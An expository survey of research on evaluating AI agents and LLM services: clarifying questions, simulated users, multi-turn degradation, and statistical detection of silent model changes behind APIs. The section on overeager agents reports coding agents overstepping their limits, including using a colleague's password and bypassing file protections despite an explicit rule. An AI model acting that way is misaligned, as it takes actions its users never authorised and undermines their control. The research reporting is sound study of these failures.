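Suppose a failure wastes an hour of the user's time and a question takes five minutes. A question that raises the chance of success from 40% to 70% is worth asking, since it saves 18 minutes on average. A question that raises it from 95% to 97% is not worth asking because it saves only about one minute.

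The value of an answer also depends on when the agent receives it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took tasks from LHAW and inserted the missing detail at set points in a run. On the tool-use tasks, a missing goal lowered pass@3 from 0.80 to 0.40. Supplying the goal 10% of the way through raised pass@3 to 0.78, but supplying it halfway through raised it only to 0.44. Supplying missing details about inputs still helped somewhat until about halfway. On coding tasks with a missing constraint, pass@3 was 0.68 even when the answer came 90% of the way through, compared with 0.56 without it. This is an exception to the abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none.

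### Did the agent need the missing detail?

An agent doesn't need to ask for a detail deleted from its instructions if it can work that detail out. Trinh and colleagues therefore keep a task only if reference models pass it at most 5% of the time without the missing details, and at least one passes close to 90% of the time with them. On the resulting database tasks, four models from early 2026 had a pass@3 of 86–91% with full information and below 40% when they had to ask for the missing details.

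The outcome-critical label in LHAW is less reliable. On the 31 coding tasks with this label, GPT-5.2 had a pass@3 of zero without the missing detail, but Sonnet 4.5 had a pass@3 of 45%. A small number of trials can also mislead, because an agent with a 30% chance of success fails three times in a row about a third of the time. An evaluator should therefore repeat the check for each new model before counting its failure to ask as an error.

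Like the hidden tests for MBPP, UnderSpecBench depends on its designers' reading of each request, so an agent that acts on another reasonable reading may be marked as overstepping. Ji and colleagues based the tasks on documented incidents and software behaviour to reduce this risk.

### Simulated users

Simulated users tend to be more helpful than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, most of which gave more information at the start and complained less. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing the model that played the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage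 points. A simulated customer may also give a phone number before the agent asks for it. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that the task then no longer tests whether the agent would ask, yet the agent's score barely changes.

All three studies concern customer service. The simulated users in Ambig-SWE, LHAW and HiL-Bench wait for a question, so they are less likely to reveal the answer too soon. But they have the full specification and never get tired of answering. In Ambig-SWE, the simulated user even knew which files needed changes, which someone reporting a bug often wouldn't. So the gains from asking are probably larger than they would be with real users. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig's test of answerability has a related problem, because a real user may know things that she left out of the original issue, or may have forgotten what she wrote.

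### Telling agents what they may do

Instructions about when to ask questions can change the result as much as the choice of model. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting with it and waiting for questions, or that she was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, and the gain in partial progress on the tasks fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points.

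How often agents ask questions is hard to compare across studies. On office tasks from the same source, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%, while Gulati and colleagues found 52%, 23% and 0% for the same models. Both studies gave the agents a tool for asking, but they selected different tasks and may have described the tool differently. The scaffold can also change the rate, as Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

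Agents also overstep less often when the prompt states the limits of the task. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that contained two junk files and the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt listed what the agent was allowed to do, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the researchers deleted that list. A benchmark that states the limits therefore tests whether an agent follows them, but provides little evidence of whether it would infer them.

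Agents may overstep less in ordinary work than in tests designed to tempt them. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model continue them as the user. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations, and about 70% of the 900 continuations received the lowest score for overreach. The rate varied widely by situation. Agents used a colleague's password in only 1–6% of runs, but more often treated questions such as "why is this slow?" as requests to change the code. When the researchers added an explicit rule against bypassing file protections, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes still did.

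## Instructions revealed over several turns

A user who leaves a requirement out of a request can add it later. By then the model may have guessed at the requirement, and its earlier answer remains part of the input for the next one. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this lowers performance. They split complete instructions into pieces, which they call shards, and had a simulated user reveal one per turn.

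### Splitting an instruction

One of their arithmetic problems concerns Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The split version has five pieces, in roughly these words:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is against his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
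4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

A model that responds after the fourth piece will probably give three hours as its answer. When the fifth piece arrives, the model has to discard that answer and start again.

GPT-4o proposed the pieces for each instruction, and the researchers checked and edited them. The first piece always gives the overall goal, and the others have to make sense in any order. The researchers discarded an instruction if presenting its pieces together in one message gave an average score below 80% of the score on the original wording.

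On most tasks, GPT-4o-mini simulates the user by choosing the piece that best fits the conversation so far and rewording it to sound natural. It also checks whether each reply contains a full answer and, if so, extracts that answer for the benchmark's usual check. The conversation ends when the model being tested answers correctly or the pieces run out. That model may ask questions, like the agents in the previous section, but nothing in its prompt encourages this or indicates that more details will follow.

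As a control, the model receives all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, with the same rewording as in the conversation. If a model does well on the list but badly in the conversation, the rewording isn't the cause.

### Results for 15 models

The experiment used 600 instructions from six tasks and 15 models available in spring 2025, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ran each instruction ten times in each of the three forms, at temperature 1, producing over 200,000 conversations. GPT-4.1 had the following average scores out of 100.

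| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Arithmetic problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Document summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model scored lower in conversation on every task, by 39% on average. When the models received all the pieces at once, they kept 95.1% of their original scores, partly because the researchers had already discarded instructions that lost too much when split. The 39% figure averages relative losses, so GPT-4.1's 13-point loss on summaries, which halved its score, counts for more than its 24-point loss on Python functions. Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost 36% and 39%.

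The scoring rule favours the conversations, because a model can make several attempts in a conversation and passes if any is correct, but has only one attempt when it gets the full instruction.

To check whether the simulator had caused the 39% drop, the researchers read a sample of conversations from four tasks (the paper gives the sample size as both 100 and 200). The simulated user revealed exactly one complete piece of the instruction in 96.0% of its turns, and some of its mistakes were corrected later in the conversation. The researchers judged 97.8% of the conversations valid, so simulator errors explain very little of the drop.

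### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues describe the scores $S_1,\dots,S_N$ from $N$ runs of one instruction with three numbers, which they then average over instructions:

$$\bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i, \qquad A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$\bar P$ is average performance. $A$, which the researchers call aptitude, is the score in a good run, and $U$, unreliability, is the gap in score between a good run and a bad one. Compared with the original instructions, conversations lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, to about 50 points. The researchers conclude that models lose much more reliability than aptitude.

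However, these measures give odd results on the four tasks where each run scores either 100 (pass) or 0 (fail). With ten runs and linear interpolation, the 90th percentile is a tenth of the way from the second-highest score to the highest, and the 10th percentile is nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second-lowest.

| Successes in ten runs | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
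| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

Average unreliability therefore does little more than count the tasks with mixed results. A task the model solves in two of ten runs gets the same score as one it solves in eight.

A general decline in performance also looks like a loss of reliability on this measure. If the chance of success on every task fell from 95% to 60%, expected aptitude would stay near 100, while expected unreliability would rise from about 12 to about 96. So a small fall in aptitude means only that the models could still solve most of the same tasks at least twice in ten conversations. Aptitude is useful to someone who can start again after a failure, but average performance and pass^k are better measures of how often a model fails.

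The values also depend on the number of runs. With five runs, a task with one or four successes has an unreliability of 60 instead of 10, so studies with different numbers of runs aren't directly comparable.

### Temperature, reminders and fewer pieces

One remedy the researchers tested on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini was lowering the temperature from 1 to 0. On 40 instructions given in full, this cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. In conversation, GPT-4o's unreliability fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 50. Some of the remaining variation came from the simulated user, which still ran at temperature 1 and worded its messages differently each time. But with the user at temperature 0 as well, unreliability was still about 30 for both models, which the researchers attribute to numerical noise building up over several turns.

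Reminding the model of earlier instructions helped more. On the four pass/fail tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with the original instructions and 59.1 when they were spread over a conversation. Repeating all the earlier pieces at every turn raised the conversation score to 65.3. Restating everything in an added final message raised it to 76.6, though a real system can't know which message will be the last. When given all the pieces at once in a new conversation, GPT-4o scored 90.9. The difference may be due to the earlier wrong answers, which were still in the conversation when the model got the reminders. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model for a summary of everything they have told it, then paste that summary into a new conversation.

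The researchers divided 31 instructions into one to eight pieces. Both models became much less reliable with only two pieces, and further splitting made little difference.

Spreading a task over several turns is harmless if each turn can be completed separately. Models scored about the same when they translated a German document two sentences at a time as when they received the whole document at once. Problems seem to arise when a new detail requires the model to change an answer it has already given.

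The transcripts support this explanation. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first gave a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since harder instructions may also prompt earlier guesses. Models also seemed to build on their old answers instead of replacing them. Even the correct Python functions were 27% longer than those written from the full instruction.

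### Separating rewording from delay

ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference, named the paper one of its outstanding papers, and other researchers have since applied its method to newer models and different tasks. In September 2026, Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested systems that search a document collection and add the passages they find to the prompt, known as retrieval-augmented generation. They split 750 questions that each require several facts, and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, running each question five times. The total loss can be divided into two parts:

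$$\bar P_{\text{full}}-\bar P_{\text{turns}} = (\bar P_{\text{full}}-\bar P_{\text{list}}) + (\bar P_{\text{list}}-\bar P_{\text{turns}})$$

The first bracket is the loss from rewording the question as a list of pieces, and the second is the loss from spreading those pieces over several turns. The figures below are in points of F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. In these tests, each search used all the user's messages up to that point.

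| Search method | Lost to rewording | Lost across turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| Dense (compares meanings numerically) | 7.2 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| HippoRAG (looks up names in a graph) | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Rewording alone hurt the keyword search more than the whole change from the full question to the conversation did. Splitting the question into turns recovered some of that loss, because each turn gave the search another chance to find the right passages. HippoRAG first extracts names from the question, so rewording hardly affected it, and most of its loss came from the turns. An evaluator who compared only the full question with the conversation would see similar total losses for the two systems and miss their different causes.

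Even in pairs of runs where the models retrieved every necessary passage both times, their average score was 11.6 points lower in conversation than with the full question. Scoring three of the ten models with a judge model gave nearly the same overall gap as F1, so different wording in the answers doesn't explain that gap.

With search, the average relative loss was 11.7%, much smaller than the 39% in the 2025 experiment, although the tasks and scoring were different. Gemma-4-31B's score barely fell, from 44.3 to 43.6, but its unreliability rose from 7.6 to 15.0 because its best runs improved while its worst got worse. Handa and Azad count the best attempt in each conversation, so the extra attempts may have contributed to the improvement. OpenAI's newer 5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost more, falling from 57.4 to 52.0, and its unreliability rose from 11.4 to 16.4.

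Unreliability doesn't always rise, however. Without search, it was 16.5 for full questions and 16.3 for conversations, while aptitude fell by 4.0 points, so the models did worse in both good and bad runs.

Reminders also worked better in some of these systems than in the 2025 experiment. A final message restating the question recovered 92–123% of the gap for the three search methods that first extract names or keywords. It recovered 7–39% for the other four, probably because the restated list was a poor search query.

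### Training models to wait

A model can usually solve a task when it gets all the pieces at once, so its output in that case can be used to train it for conversations where the pieces arrive over several turns. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (*Found in Conversation*, May 2026) used this method to train five small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained each model on example conversations in which the assistant asks for missing details or waits, and answers only at the end. Then they ran it on two versions of the same problem, one with all the pieces in a single message and one with a piece per turn. They adjusted the model so that its probabilities for the final answer in the conversation moved closer to the original model's probabilities given the single message.

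The share of the gap that training closes is

$$R = \frac{\text{new score in conversation}-\text{old score in conversation}}{\text{old score with all pieces}-\text{old score in conversation}}$$

On arithmetic problems, Phi-4's accuracy in conversation rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. It originally scored 89.4% when it saw all the pieces at once, so $R$, the share of the gap closed, is 75%. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, which closed the whole gap. The example conversations alone raised Llama's accuracy to 55.6%, which is experimental evidence that premature answers cause part of the drop. Four methods that need no training, such as an instruction to wait for all the details, helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

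A little further training also improved the trained models on database queries and tool calls. Training lowered the smallest model's accuracy when it received all the pieces at once, from 60.2% to 52.6%. Chen and colleagues made the training and test conversations by the same procedure, in which a simulated user supplies every detail and doesn't change her mind. In a preliminary test, one trained model did about as well when the user stated false values and later corrected them. The main results are average accuracies, so they don't show how much the variation between runs shrank.

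Other proposed remedies change either the model or its input. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers and abstaining, while *MAIGO* (2026) has the model learn from its own behaviour with a cleaned-up history. In *MT-OSC*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and alter the conversation history it receives. *SeDT* (2026) similarly reconstructs a single complete instruction from the history before the model carries out the task.

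### How closely this resembles real conversations

Real users rarely reveal a task in five separate pieces. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) analysed 670 conversations from a commercial collection and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset, all in English and with at least two user messages. It used keyword rules to detect nine kinds of content, such as a budget, a location or a correction. About one follow-up message in five added a kind the user hadn't mentioned before (19.4% and 21.2% in the two collections). Only 11.0% and 7.1% of conversations had more than one such message. The true shares are probably higher, because the rules miss unusual phrasing and ignore a second detail of the same kind.

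Judging by the two-piece experiment, one later addition may be enough to cause trouble, but that experiment covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Users often leave information out. Laban and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which people hired to reproduce complete instructions in a chat gave all the information only 34% of the time.

In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) tested models on follow-up questions that real patients had asked doctors on Reddit. Between the first and third questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 by 16.2 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 72.3 by 25.0 points. These conversations are more realistic, but they don't measure the effect of spreading one task's instructions over several turns, because each turn contains a new question, which may be harder than the one before.

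Laban and colleagues believe that their simulation understates the problem, since their simulated users always supply every necessary detail and never misunderstand a reply or give up. But a real user who reads that Jay needs three hours might object that the answer ignores melting, which could help the model more than a new fact alone. The 39% drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much worse models do in everyday conversations. An airline could get a more relevant figure for its own agent by splitting test requests across turns the way its customers do. For example, the simulated customer could mention a second passenger only after the agent has proposed a flight.

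## Detecting that the model behind an interface has changed

An airline's refund agent usually runs on another company's model, which the airline's software reaches through an application programming interface (API). The airline sees only the model's replies, so it can take a long time to notice a change or fault. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

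A model's replies to the same prompt can vary even when the model hasn't changed. An auditor therefore sends the same prompts at two times and tests whether both sets of replies could have come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible reply had the same probability both times.

### Null hypotheses and false alarms

The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed and both sets of replies come from the same distribution. The auditor picks a statistic that measures how much the sets differ, then works out how large it would be by chance. One way is a permutation test, in which she pools all the replies, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the statistic, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. If 20 of 1,000 shuffles do, the p-value is 0.02. With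 a threshold of 0.05, she rejects the null hypothesis and reports a change.

A false alarm is a reported change when the model has not changed. With a 5% significance threshold, about one in 20 tests of an unchanged model produces a false alarm. Power is the probability of detecting a real change. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also power.

Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the ROC AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. If we pick one random comparison between a changed model and its original, and another between the original and itself, the AUC is the probability that the first gives the larger statistic. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold will produce.

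### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text itself. The auditor samples several replies to each prompt from a trusted reference and from the API. She then measures the similarity $k$ of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token (or the same character, if the API returns only text). The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

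$$\text{MMD} = \text{E}[k(\text{ref},\text{ref}')] + \text{E}[k(\text{API},\text{API}')] - 2\,\text{E}[k(\text{ref},\text{API})]$$

The first two terms are the average similarity of two replies from the same source, and the last is twice the average similarity of replies from different sources. Suppose each reply is one word. The reference returns "approve" 80% of the time and "deny" 20%, while the API returns "approve" 60% of the time and "deny" 40%. Two replies from the reference match 68% of the time, two from the API match 52% of the time, and one from each match 56% of the time. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08. If the two distributions were the same, it would be zero apart from sampling noise.

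In the main experiment, the models continued 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, writing up to 50 tokens per reply. The altered models were either quantized (stored with less precise numbers so they need fewer resources to run) or watermarked (adjusted to put a hidden statistical pattern in their text). With an average of ten replies per prompt and a 5% threshold, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit copies.

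Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. All 31 served Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run the originals as the reference. They flagged 11 endpoints as different from the originals. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

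The method also works for other kinds of output. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an agent's choice of tools.

### Log-probability tracking

Detecting a small change in a model's token probabilities from sampled text takes many replies. If an update raises a token's probability from 40% to 41%, an auditor who sees only text needs about 38,000 replies from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance threshold. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which let the auditor see such a shift almost directly.

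These log-probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, for the numerical reasons described in the first section, so a single comparison isn't enough. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average several responses:

1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Do this ten times.
2. Repeat this later, or with another endpoint.
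3. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log-probability in that list.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each set.
5. Calculate the average difference over all $m$ tokens, and use a permutation test to see whether it is larger than chance would produce.

With $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ as the averages for token $i$ in the two sets, the statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\bar a_i-\bar b_i|$$

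For example, if one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10, $S$ is 0.11.

A one-token prompt is usually enough to detect a change, because most changes to a model, such as further training, alter nearly all its weights and so affect its output on unrelated prompts. A 33-token prompt improved the AUC by only about one percentage point over the one-token prompt "x".

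### Results on TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with Model Equality Testing and a multiple-choice test on TinyChange, their benchmark of deliberately altered models, which the first section describes. The multiple-choice test gave the model 100 questions on abstract algebra and compared its accuracy on each one.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
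|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the algebra questions is its lower price. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one response to each prompt per hour, so a new set of ten responses takes ten hours to collect. Collecting a new set every hour would cost ten times as much, which is still only $1.40 a year for log-probability tracking.

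Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its original evaluation, mainly because many of TinyChange's alterations are much smaller than quantization or a watermark. When the researchers deleted weights, Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only after half were gone, whereas log-probability tracking reached it after about one in a thousand. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that changes a model very little. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary training step.

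The five original models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence of how well methods detect changes in the much larger models that most commercial services run.

### When the interface returns only text

Most APIs don't return log-probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by some of the same researchers, describes an alternative that needs only the text of the replies. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token of the reply.

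The temperature formula from the first section shows why ties help. If only two tokens matter and the first one's raw score is higher by $d$, its probability is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose an update raises $d$ by 0.05. The probability of the first token then changes as follows.

| Gap before the update | At temperature 1 | At temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50% to 51% | 50% to 99% |
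| 1 | 73% to 74% | 100% to 100% |

When two tokens are tied as the most likely next token, a tiny update to the model can make it return only one of them at a low temperature. An ordinary prompt would give the same token before and after the update. Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and numerical noise on busy servers make near-ties behave like exact ties.

To find border inputs, the auditor sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. She then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal share of each answer. At each later check, she sends the five prompts three times each and calculates the total variation distance for each prompt, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares. The test statistic is the average distance over the five prompts.

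Averaging is necessary because three replies are a small sample. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, all three replies will match a quarter of the time by chance. With five such prompts, at least one will get three matching replies in 76% of checks, even if the model hasn't changed.

On an extended TinyChange with nine models, this method had an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token wasn't visible and the method couldn't be used.

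They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days in early 2026 and detected eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 now went to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

### Monitoring 189 endpoints

An auditor who tests many endpoints every hour gets many false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months in 2025. If they had run the test hourly with a 5% threshold, and no model had ever changed, they would have expected

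$$189 \times 24 \times 0.05 \approx 227$$

false alarms a day.

A standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare many features of a model's writing, such as its sentiment and range of vocabulary. For 4,536 tests a day, it would lower the threshold from 5% to about 0.001%. But even a strict threshold doesn't separate important changes from tiny ones, and some endpoints are always noisy.

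Chauvin and colleagues instead compared each endpoint with its own recent history. Every hour they calculated $S$ between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them. They reported a change only if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its average over the previous 100 values and above 1.0. An $S$ of 1.0 is a large difference, since it means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

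This rule prevents excessive alarms, but its false-alarm rate is unknown. It is also much less sensitive than the TinyChange results might suggest. It could miss a small update, and it could miss a gradual one because each comparison covers only two days.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, though users might expect those to be more stable because anyone can download the original. Most monitored endpoints served open-weight models, which explains only part of the imbalance. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints were the proprietary ones, as the counts suggest, open-weight endpoints averaged about 1.1 suspected changes a year and proprietary ones about 0.3.

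No one has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply. Nebius and one other declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) limit false alarms from repeated testing by accumulating evidence of change from a fixed baseline. They use e-values, scores that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. In the standard scheme, the auditor multiplies successive e-values and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. For an unchanged model, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long testing continues. With 189 unchanged endpoints, the auditor would expect at most about nine false alarms in total.

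The drawback is that small changes can take longer to detect. In controlled tests, Leshin and colleagues' system detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### A change, or a different model?

Real but harmless changes can also set off alarms. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system flagged an endpoint run by the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change that was probably just a superficial difference in how the software converts tokens to text, since the probabilities had stayed the same.

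Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the auditor wants to know. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether resellers were substituting cheaper models. They tested five models, each with six combinations of added instructions, temperature and retrieved documents. Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in 29 of the 30 cases where the model was the same but the settings differed, and in 1 of 16 where both were the same. But those settings change the distribution of replies, so those 29 alarms were correct by the test's own definition.

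Their own method is less affected by differences in settings. They ask questions about obscure numerical facts that the reference model answers consistently, even if wrongly, and count how often the reseller's answers differ. The method raised no false alarms in the same 30 cases and detected all 60 substitutions. When they tested 28 resellers' endpoints, it flagged seven, six of which were supposed to be Claude models.

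Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested newer models in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They asked each model to choose from short lists of options such as numbers or colours, 250 times in all, and compared how often it chose each option. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. For the four models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. However, only one in 16 comparisons involved an unchanged model, so the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%. Changes to the prompt could also trigger the test, which flagged GPT-6 Sol every time the researchers added a neutral persona or a long irrelevant text.

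Detecting a change doesn't show whether the model got better or worse. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with differences in accuracy on a coding benchmark and found only a moderate relationship ($R^2$ = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints had very different outputs but similar accuracy because both failed nearly every task, but in different ways. An airline that gets an alarm still has to run its own refund tests to find out whether the change harms its customers.

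Tests of the first token can also miss changes that appear only later in a reply, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. Faults that affect only some requests are hard to catch too. If a fault affects 16% of requests, as happened at the peak of Anthropic's bugs, there is a 59% chance that three test requests will all miss it.

### Is it still the model that was evaluated?

A safety evaluation applies to a service only if the service still runs the configuration that the evaluators tested, including its hidden instructions, filters and software. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, from May 2026, argues that evaluators should check this instead of relying on the model's name. It calls a claim "bound" if later users can establish that the name still leads to the tested configuration. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but nobody can tell whether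 it applies to the current one.

A provider's labels are not enough to tell whether the model behind an interface has changed. One paper analyses 69,600 readings of `system_fingerprint`, a code that OpenAI's API returned to identify the configuration behind each response. The readings came from sending the same prompt with the same settings to six model names from March to May 2026. Even the steadiest, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 18.8% of its responses. Another dated version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, returned 129 codes.

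These codes do not prove that the models' behaviour changed. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 at OpenAI between June and December 2025. The periods differ and the study's detection threshold was high, but together the two results suggest that a provider can rotate through many configurations without a large effect on the output. The code therefore changes too often to indicate when an evaluation has gone out of date.

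In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the documentation and APIs of nine model developers. All nine offered versioned names, but none let outsiders confirm that a response came from the model described in a safety report. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months. Six of the nine had terms of service that restrict outside benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, which may discourage the testing described above.

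Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate as an example of better identification. The hosting company labels each deployment with a content hash, a code calculated from the deployment's files that changes if they do. *Referential Security* proposes a stronger method, cryptographic attestation, in which protected hardware signs each response together with a record of the exact configuration that produced it. This could expose even a deliberately concealed change, but only if the provider installs and runs it honestly.

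Outside testing doesn't need the provider's cooperation, but a provider that recognises the test prompts could send them to the old model and everything else to the new one. A request for one token in reply to "x" is easy to recognise. The paper recommends publishing some prompts so that others can repeat the test, and keeping a second set secret and changing it regularly. If the public prompts show no change but the secret ones do, the provider may have adapted to the test.

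## Measuring how behaviour has changed

To find out whether a change has made a service better or worse, an evaluator runs tasks with known answers on the old and new versions and compares the results.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known comparison of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks, including deciding whether a number is prime. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of 500 primes correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

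But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model would score 100% if it always answered "yes" and zero if it always answered "no". AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reported a test of the same versions on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. The model's default answer had changed, but that is weak evidence that it had lost any ability.

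Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The June version answered "composite" for 98.7% of the numbers, so it did about as well as a program that always gives that answer. The March version did much better than the critique suggested, probably because these composites were easier. AI as Normal Technology had excluded numbers with factors below 30, whereas more than half of the composites in Chen and colleagues' range are even.

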